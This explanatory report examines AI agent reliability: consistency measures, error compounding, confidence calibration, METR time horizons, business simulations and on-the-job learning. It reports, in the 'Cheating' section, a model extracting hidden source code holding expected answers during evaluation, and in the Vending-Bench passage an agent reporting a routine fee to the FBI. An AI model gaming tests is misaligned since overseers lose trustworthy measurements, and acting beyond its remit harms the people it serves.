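Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when only the wording of the request changed.

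The first version of the study, from February 2026, understated agents' consistency because a formula error scored every task with mixed results as zero. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction. The team also blocked three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including from copies on the web. The main finding held after both changes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The tracker does not cover Opus 4.8 or the models that have since surpassed it.

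How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how each is scored. Accuracy in the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, because even weak agents score well on robustness. The two are also strongly correlated, at about 0.92 across the tracker's 15 agents. This lends some support to the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that it holds only close to perfect accuracy, and that two equally accurate agents can fail in quite different ways.

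A high reliability score does not make an agent useful, because an agent that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of GAIA's questions correctly and scored 0.79 for reliability, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists another agent that scored 0.82 for reliability but answered only 25.7% of the questions correctly.

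### How errors compound

Small differences in reliability matter more in longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a 100-step task without an error 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To succeed 90% of the time, it needs to get about 99.9% of steps right, or make about a tenth as many errors.

This calculation assumes that one error ruins the result. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them would also finish about 90% of the time. Agents are good at some repairs. When Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into the tools with a probability of 20%, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their usual accuracy. If each tool call had a 20% chance of failing, an agent that could not recover would get through ten calls only 11% of the time. But a broken tool usually returns an error message,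 which makes the fault easier to notice than an out-of-date price that comes with no warning.

Steps also differ in difficulty. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 323 tasks in simulated versions of three products from the Chinese company Tencent, such as arranging a meeting and booking a room for it. A program compared the final database with the correct one and gave no partial credit. The models made an average of 60 tool calls per task and succeeded in 54.6% of runs. The simple calculation gives about the same rate if each call is right 99% of the time.

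When the models could write short programs that combined many calls, the average number of calls fell to 16. If each call had succeeded 99% of the time, the success rate would have risen to 85%, but it rose only to 64%. The comparison is rough because one program can contain many operations. Still, programs helped most with filtering and collecting data and least with judging exact limits, such as whether a room was large enough. This suggests that a few hard decisions caused many of the failures, regardless of how many routine steps a task involved.

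Without the programs, models that made more calls tended to do better (a correlation of 0.57), which is the opposite of what the simple calculation predicts. Models that made few calls had often acted before they had all the information.

### Two ways to succeed 60% of the time

An average of 60% can describe an agent that succeeds at every task 60% of the time. It can also describe one that always succeeds at 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), who created τ-bench, proposed a measure that separates the two. *Pass^k* is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of a task. If p is its success rate on a task and its runs are independent, then:

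pass^k = the average of pᵏ over all tasks

An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task has a pass^3, the chance of succeeding in all three runs of a task, of 0.6³, or 22%. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^3 of 60%. A firm can give the second agent the tasks it always gets right and keep the others, but it has no safe task to give the first. When Yao and colleagues introduced the measure, GPT-4o succeeded in all eight runs on fewer than 25% of τ-bench's online shopping tasks.

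Newer agents fall between these extremes. In E-Bench, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 72.0% of runs. It succeeded in all three runs on 57.6% of tasks, in one or two runs on 25.4%, and in none on 17.0%. If its chance of success had been 72% on every task, it would have succeeded in all three runs on only 37% of them.

Consistency limits how much work a firm can delegate to an AI system when the work must be right every time, even if the system's average success rate stays the same. GPT-5.5 averages 72%, but such a firm could delegate at most 57.6% of the tasks to it. The true share is probably lower, because a task with only a 90% chance of success still passes three runs in a row 73% of the time. If GPT-5.5 had the same average but either always or never succeeded at each task, the firm could delegate 72% of them.

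Princeton's measure of consistency supports a similar conclusion. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's chance of success on that task. The score is 1 if the result is always the same and 0 if the agent succeeds exactly half the time. An agent with a 60% chance on every task would score 0.04, or about 0.23 if measured over only five runs. In Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model succeeded 60.3% of the time on average and scored 0.795, so its failures mostly recur on the same tasks. A firm that regularly does similar work could learn from its records which tasks those are, but it would need another way to anticipate failures on unfamiliar tasks.

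### Confidence and hallucination

The agent could supply that warning by reporting how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues measure two properties of these reports. An agent has good *calibration* if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. It has good *discrimination* if it reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails.

An agent can have good calibration without good discrimination. If it succeeds 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every task, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help a clerk decide which results to check. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.567. GPT-5.5 scored 0.720, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline,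 clean)*, so its confidence ratings would be some help in deciding what to check. Both figures come from only 26 tasks. The most accurate agent in the tracker had an average discrimination score of 0.54 over the two tests.

Poor discrimination is a particular problem with *hallucinations*, which are false or invented statements that a model presents as fact. Rabanser and colleagues describe a research assistant whose web search fails. A reliable agent tries again and reports that a source was unavailable, while an unreliable one may invent what the source would have said. The invented passage can read just as well as a true one, so a reader can't tell which parts to check.

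### When checking destroys the saving

An agent saves time only if it succeeds often enough to make up for the time spent checking its work, which OpenAI's estimate of the time GPT-5 would save also takes into account. For example, a hypothetical clerk takes 10 minutes to process an invoice herself. If she checks all of the agent's work, catches every mistake and redoes the failed invoices herself, her average time per invoice is the checking time plus 10 minutes times the agent's error rate.

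| Agent's error rate | 1-minute check | 5-minute check | 9-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| 10% | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 30% | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 50% | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 90% | 10 | 14 | 18 |

She saves time only where the figure is below 10. The saving disappears at this error rate:

(time to do the task − time to check it) ÷ time to redo it

Suppose a task takes a worker ten minutes, and she has to redo it whenever an AI agent gets it wrong. If checking the agent's work takes one minute, the agent saves her time on average as long as it is wrong less than 90% of the time. If checking takes nine minutes, it must be wrong less than 10% of the time. If she could correct each mistake in two minutes instead of starting again, that 10% limit would rise to 50%.

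Nine minutes is a realistic checking time for an invoice like the one for the boxes, because she can confirm the $39,600 only by finding the message about the new price herself. Even an agent that never made a mistake would then save her only one minute per invoice while she kept checking, so most of the potential time saving comes from not having to check.

An agent that can identify which of its outputs are likely to be wrong could save time without making fewer mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 10% of invoices wrong, and a clerk takes nine minutes to check an invoice or ten to process one herself. If she has to check every invoice and redo the wrong ones, she spends an average of ten minutes per invoice and saves no time. If the agent marks a fifth of the invoices as doubtful and these include all its mistakes, she can check only those, and her average falls to (0.2 × 9) + (0.1 × 10), or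 2.8 minutes. If the marks missed one mistake in ten, 1% of all invoices would go through wrong, and the firm would have to weigh those losses against the time saved.

### What firms and users report

Prunty and colleagues cite surveys in which business leaders regularly name reliability as a major barrier to adopting AI, often ahead of cost or lack of capability. Rabanser and colleagues report that unreliability was the most common concern among the about 81,000 users Anthropic surveyed. This category included hallucinations, other inaccuracies and the work of checking for them.

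These answers show what bothers people, which may not be what stops them from using AI, since the people in Anthropic's survey were using it despite their concern. A broad category such as unreliability also can't show whether users would benefit more from fewer mistakes or from better warnings. Users may misjudge the cause and blame the agent for an error that came from an out-of-date file. Stronger evidence would come from records of how much work firms give AI, and how much of it they check, before and after a model becomes more consistent.

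### Unpredictability and cheap verification

Prunty and colleagues argue that firms should worry more about unpredictability than about error itself. A weaker system that fails only on identifiable kinds of task can be easier to deploy than a more accurate one whose failures follow no pattern, because the firm can send those tasks to a person. If failures follow no pattern, the firm must either review everything, which cancels much of the saving, or accept a risk it can't estimate.

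This argument holds only if checking results is expensive. If a firm can recognise a correct result in seconds, inconsistency is an advantage, because the firm can rerun the agent until one attempt passes. The agent with a 60% chance on every task would succeed at least once in three attempts 94% of the time, while the perfectly consistent agent would stay at 60%. In E-Bench, Opus 4.8 with the ability to write programs succeeded in 81.1% of single runs, and it solved 92.6% of tasks at least once in three runs.

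Programmers can often check code by running automated tests, though tests miss some faults. Rabanser and colleagues instead attribute the wide adoption of AI coding assistants to human review of code before it takes effect. Such review usually takes a lot of staff time, and software firms found that pull requests increased faster than the number of reviewers. Most office work is harder to check automatically. The program that graded E-Bench was given the right answers, which a firm using an agent for real work would not already have.

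Repeated attempts also have to be harmless. An agent can rewrite a spreadsheet formula three times in a test copy, but it can't send a customer three different refunds and then choose the correct one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to the four dimensions for systems that act on the outside world, and notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. If a firm can't check work cheaply or undo it, the agent has to be right the first time or recognise when to ask for help.

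## Long-horizon planning and execution

An agent can do each step of a job correctly and still fail at the job as a whole. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than with any single action. To close a firm's books for the month, for example, an agent has to choose a sensible order of work, such as reconciling the bank account before preparing the trial balance (*planning*), and then carry it out (*execution*). It also has to know which of 400 invoices it has already posted (*state tracking*) and change its plan when the bank's file turns out to be missing three days of data (*revision*).

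Some long jobs consist of short tasks that can be done independently. METR would not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could solve one each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives debugging a complex system as an example of a typical long task. Each repair reveals new problems, and understanding them requires knowing what has already been tried.

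### Planning puzzles

PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests planning almost in isolation from other skills. In its best-known puzzles, Blocksworld, a model lists the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. The prompt states all the rules, nothing changes unexpectedly, and a program checks whether the list works. GPT-4 solved about a third of the 600 standard puzzles. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, solved 97.8%.

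o1-preview did much worse on two harder versions of the puzzles. It solved 52.8% when unrelated words replaced the names of the moves, leaving the logic unchanged. It solved about 24% of puzzles that kept the ordinary names but needed at least 20 moves.

Newer models plan better. In 2025 Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave GPT-5 puzzles from an international planning competition, and it solved about as many as LAMA, a well-known planning program. Disguising the words in the puzzles still lowered its score, but by less than in earlier studies of other models. Leading models are therefore fairly good at choosing a plan when someone has written down every rule and possible move, but firms seldom do that. OpenAI's research agents still struggle to plan experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

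### Execution with the plan supplied

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested execution alone by supplying the plan. They gave models a list that paired words with numbers. On each turn, a model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Even small models did this almost perfectly at first, but their accuracy fell quickly over later turns. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer, even though all the models were given the knowledge and plan they needed.

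Part of the decline came from the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers put more wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors on later turns. Each turn counted as correct if the model had added properly to its previous total, so an old error did not count twice. Making ordinary models larger did not fix this. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

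In an office, a spreadsheet could keep the running total, so this weakness is easy to fix. External tracking is harder when the state includes promises to customers, late deliveries and price changes.

### Running a business

Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, includes all of these. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the first version, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But every model had runs that collapsed. Typically, an agent assumed an order had arrived, failed to stock the machine and never worked out why. In one run, Claude treated the business as closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Andon Labs found no clear link between these collapses and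 the point at which the model's working memory filled up, which suggests that the agents were failing at revision rather than simply forgetting.

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. Claude Opus 4.5 finished with about $5,000 in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, so even a model that stays on task all year can be far from running the business well.

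Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's office. AISI cites this experiment, Project Vend, as evidence that agents struggle in realistic settings, because the shop did not turn a profit. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and let customers talk it into discounts, which looks more like poor commercial judgement than an inability to follow a long plan. In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claude better records and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks became rare, but the model and the harness changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

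### METR's time horizon

A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. It covers planning, execution, state tracking and revision together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which METR estimates in three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's guess if there are no reliable times.
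2. The agent attempts each task, usually six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's success to the length of the task, and reads off the lengths at which the curve passes 50% and 80%.

The curve can be written as:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are usually several times faster at tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each project, like a freelancer on the first day, so the two hours don't represent an experienced employee's work.

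#### Current estimates

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 50% horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR had first published an estimate of 14 hours 30 minutes for Opus 4.6, before correcting a curve-fitting error in March. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours.

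The interval is wide because METR had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do. METR (2026) notes in its February progress report that most tasks used for the original estimates had taken people 8 hours or less. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker on tasks that call for judgement.

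#### Doubling times

The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Other estimates for recent models are closer to four months.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much these figures depend on the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been tested.

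Doubling the time horizon may also represent a larger improvement at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed most of the easy range between GPT-4 and o1, which reached 40 minutes in December 2024, so some of the growth in that period may come from measuring progress in minutes. This can't explain the growth since then.

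#### Cheating

How evaluators score cheating has become another large source of uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR concluded that the model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

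In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, solves 50 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 71% if METR drops the runs with cheating. The same task length could therefore be the model's 50% horizon or its 80% horizon, depending on how cheating is counted. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who needs honest work, but it may understate what the model could have done without the shortcut.

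### Ord's constant-hazard hypothesis

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a simple rule might explain METR's original results. If an agent has the same chance of fatal error in every minute of a task (as measured in human time), its success halves with each further horizon length:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. A success rate of p = 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with figures for o3 and GPT-5 on METR's original suite, taken from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*.

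| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The prediction is too high each time, and the error is greatest for the newest model. Opus 4.5 fails more short tasks and fewer long ones than the rule predicts. On tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, its chance of success is about 40% according to METR's fitted curve, compared with 25% under the rule.

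One explanation is that an agent that survives the early part of a task is less likely to fail later. Another is that tasks of equal length differ greatly in how well they suit the agent. METR's data support the second explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all six runs on fewer than 2% of them. Ord's rule could still hold within each task if every task had its own failure rate.

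Data from real work show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Since the longer tasks take about twice as long, a constant hazard would predict a success rate on them of about 0.46², or 21%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, and a constant hazard would have predicted 5% for the longer tasks. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code to run one.

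The measured 27 minutes is uncertain because METR read it off a fitted curve, in a range where Fithian found that extra length hardly makes tasks more difficult. A small change in the success rate there could move the 80% horizon a long way. Random errors in the human times would also make the curve look flatter than it is, though an error that multiplied all the times by the same factor would leave the ratio unchanged.

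How a firm should use an agent depends on why the agent fails at long tasks. If failures accumulated at a constant rate, the firm could split long jobs into short ones and check the work after each one. If failures depend mostly on the kind of task, the firm gains more from finding out which kinds the agent can do.

### Whether longer horizons forecast automation

AISI extends the seven-month trend to predict that by 2030 models will complete month-long software tasks half the time. Recent forecasts based on the trend have tended to be too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within two months, after Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts were much too conservative, though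 she warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally.

The trend is weaker evidence about other jobs. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* disputes the view that the original study confirmed AI would replace most remote workers within five years.

#### Messy work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too unlike real ones for the results to mean much. A program can grade every task, no task involves working with others, and few punish mistakes or require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis partly answers this objection, because errors in the human times would distort the trend only if they changed with task length. METR accepts much of his first objection. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks,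 and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the difference arises because METR measures task length by how long newcomers to a project take, and people who know the project may work up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a difference of three or four times.

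Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. But at a lower success rate, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle more than doubled in seven months, since they did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, which would affect both comparisons.

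#### The 50% bar

Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objects to rating a system by how long humans take to do tasks that it gets right half the time. METR replies that this 50% horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 80% horizon, and expects the same at higher success rates. It doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and would be very sensitive to any faulty tasks.

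The 50% and 80% horizons don't always grow together. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes. The 80% horizon later partly caught up, reaching about 4 hours with Claude Mythos Preview on the version of METR's chart that Naam shows. A forecast for work that needs few mistakes should use the 80% horizon and allow for periods when it barely grows.

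#### Other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, where the data are often less robust. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field where the horizon is 100 times shorter than in software would be a little over two years behind if horizons doubled every four months, and nearly four years behind if they doubled every seven months. Both figures assume the field's horizon grows at the same rate as software's. That assumption is least certain where results are hard to check automatically.

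#### Cost

A long task can also stop being worth giving to an agent before the agent becomes unable to do it. METR's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already improved many times. METR estimates, with high uncertainty, that people needed about $2,500 of work for each further 1% improvement. With up to $10,000 per run, Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

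Two of the leading human contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. To compete with them at larger budgets, an agent would have to keep finding new ideas after its first ones failed. A suite of tasks with known solutions only partly tests this ability.

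## Learning on the job and judging work that is hard to check

People who already know a project can work much faster than the newcomers METR timed, largely because of *learning on the job*, meaning lasting improvement from experience in one workplace. For example, a clerk who has processed a firm's invoices for six months remembers which supplier tends to bill twice.

AI systems have three partial substitutes:

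- **Context window:** the text that a model can work from at one time. A model can pick up a user's preferences from this text but loses them when the session ends.
- **Retrieved notes:** text that the harness saves and later puts back into the context window.
- **Retraining:** a change to the model's *weights*, the numbers that hold what it learned in training. The effect lasts, but developers usually retrain a model for all their customers, not for one firm's accounts department.

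Deployed models don't update their own weights, as the blog post *Continual Learning* explains, so at work they depend on their context and notes.

### An employee who forgets every evening

Suppose a capable new clerk forgets everything about the firm each evening but can leave herself notes. On Monday she learns that one supplier quotes prices per pallet and writes it down, so on Tuesday she gets that supplier's invoices right. By the end of Friday she can tell at a glance when an invoice looks wrong, but she can't explain how, so she can't write it down and has to develop the skill again the following week.

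She also has to keep her notes up to date. If the supplier starts quoting prices per box and she adds the new rule without deleting the old one, she will later find two rules and not know which to follow.

A model has one advantage over her in that it could reread a year of notes before every invoice, though it might not use everything in them. If she writes a page of notes a day, she will have about 250 pages after a year, and reading them at two minutes a page would take her more than eight hours. At 500 words a page, the notes come to about 167,000 tokens, which leading models can take in at once.

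### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that the lack of this kind of learning is what keeps firms from using AI for much of their work. He was already impressed by how well models reasoned. His argument has three premises:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements, and less because of raw intelligence.
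2. Language models don't improve in this way, so users are stuck with the abilities a model has on the first day.
3. Notes, better instructions and retraining don't make up for this.

If all three are true, a model can do many separate tasks fairly well and still be a poor employee. Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that even if progress stopped, firms could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting data on each job.

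Patel supports the second premise with his own experience. He spent more than 100 hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and choose clips for his podcast, and rated the models 5 out of 10. He still paid a person to do the transcripts, because a person learns his preferences. This is one employer's experience with models that are now more than a year old.

To show that notes are a poor substitute, he imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and gives the next student written instructions. Nobody would learn to play that way. He also found that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, would undo an improvement after summarizing the session, because the summary left out the reason for it. As for retraining, his human editors became very good without anyone building a training environment for each part of their job.

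Playing the saxophone is especially hard to teach through written notes because it depends on control of the breath and fingers, whereas most rules about invoices are easy to write down. Patel himself expects text summaries to work better in software engineering than in other fields, so the third premise is stronger for some jobs than for others.

#### Replies to Patel

In a reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast page, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which training can imitate. Current systems do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt sees these as differences of degree that are already shrinking. He also suspects that simple retraining would solve Patel's podcast problem but that nobody has made it easy to use as a product, which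 would mean that part of the limit lies outside the model.

Greenblatt also argues that something else usually limits AI before lack of experience does. When he wrote, agents did worse at software engineering than people given three hours, who didn't have time to build up months of experience. The best agents' 50% time horizons have since passed three hours, so lack of experience may matter more now.

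Patel gives even odds that AI will learn as well as a person in any white-collar job by 2032. A co-writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, gives the end of 2028 instead, arguing that AI will speed up the research needed.

*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) points to companies that sell training environments for skills such as using a browser or building financial models in Excel. It argues that this training is pointless if AI models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. But the training could still pay for itself if learning on the job is a few years away.

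### Memory in *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. The abilities are adapted from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of test results.

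| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

*Long-term memory storage* is the ability to keep information from recent experience. Example tasks include formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week and recalling a grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the models' lack of this ability to amnesia. They acknowledge that developers compensate with long context windows, but consider this inefficient and expect it to fail when a task depends on weeks of accumulated context.

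The score of zero depends partly on whether the harness counts as part of the system. If the harness saved the grocery list to a file, the system could pass that test without any change to the model, and an employer would have no reason to object.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation. They also note that a system could score 90 in total with zero for memory storage and still be severely limited. Because the total is a sum, high scores in other areas can mask a serious weakness.

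The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the remaining gaps. In a comment on the article, Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028.

### Experiments with repeated tasks

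In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), three models played Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times. The card-based game is obscure enough that the models had probably not memorised how to play it well. They could take notes, and only the last fifth of the games counted, so they were free to experiment in the earlier ones. Their scores stayed flat, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an experienced player achieved. The models kept taking damage they could have avoided, and they tried few different decks.

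The models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives when given a strategy guide, though a more detailed guide later helped more. This suggests that they had trouble both working out good strategies and using ones they were given.

Newer models learn from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* (2026) compares a model's best score in two games after eight practice games with its best score in two games without practice. In July, the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored five objectives higher after practice in one version of the test, and other leading models scored two or three higher.

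A model might play well because it found a good strategy through practice or because it was more capable from the start, so a high score alone is not evidence of learning. GPT-6 Astra did much better than earlier models, partly by exploiting a single powerful card, which Epoch AI then banned.

An outside audit of the July version found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant stories and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. Notes seem to be improving. In a different set of unfamiliar games, Astra recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This supports the view that notes may be enough, at least where the lessons are rules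 a model can write down.

#### Separating learning from other abilities

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to paid work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. Later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

These totals don't show how much of the failure comes from poor learning, because ordinary unreliability could produce nearly the same scores. An agent that learned nothing and had a 76% chance of passing each level it reached would clear about 47% of the levels and finish about 25% of the tasks.

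A fairer test gives an agent the same task with and without earlier experience. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) does this with five series of 100 tasks. After each task, the agent gets feedback and can write or revise *skill files*, reusable instructions for later tasks. The benchmark compares this agent's results with those of an agent that does each task independently. Even this comparison can mislead if the tasks are familiar, because an agent may be recalling something from its original training instead of learning a new rule (*Learn2Play Bench*, 2026).

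Another approach is to estimate how much perfect learning would help. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses a simulated bank in which an agent serves customers without being given the bank's policies at the start. The best published agents complete around 25% of tasks on a single attempt. When the prompt includes the documents needed for each task, the best models still complete only about 40%. An agent that had learned every relevant policy would therefore still fail most of the tasks, which is consistent with Greenblatt's reply to Patel. But experience could also teach an agent things that aren't in the documents, such as how customers tend to describe a problem.

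### Why checking matters for training

Whether an agent learns from notes or from retraining, it needs to know when its work was good. This is hard to tell when the results take years to appear, as with a hiring decision, or when experts disagree about them, as with a legal strategy. It is also hard when quality is a matter of taste, as with the clips for Patel's podcast.

Developers have the same problem when they train models with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or person scores each attempt, and training makes the more successful approaches more likely. This works best when scores are quick, cheap and accurate. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one or run tests on code in seconds. Scoring 1,000 attempts with expert comparisons like GDPval's would take more than 1,000 hours, and the experts would often disagree.

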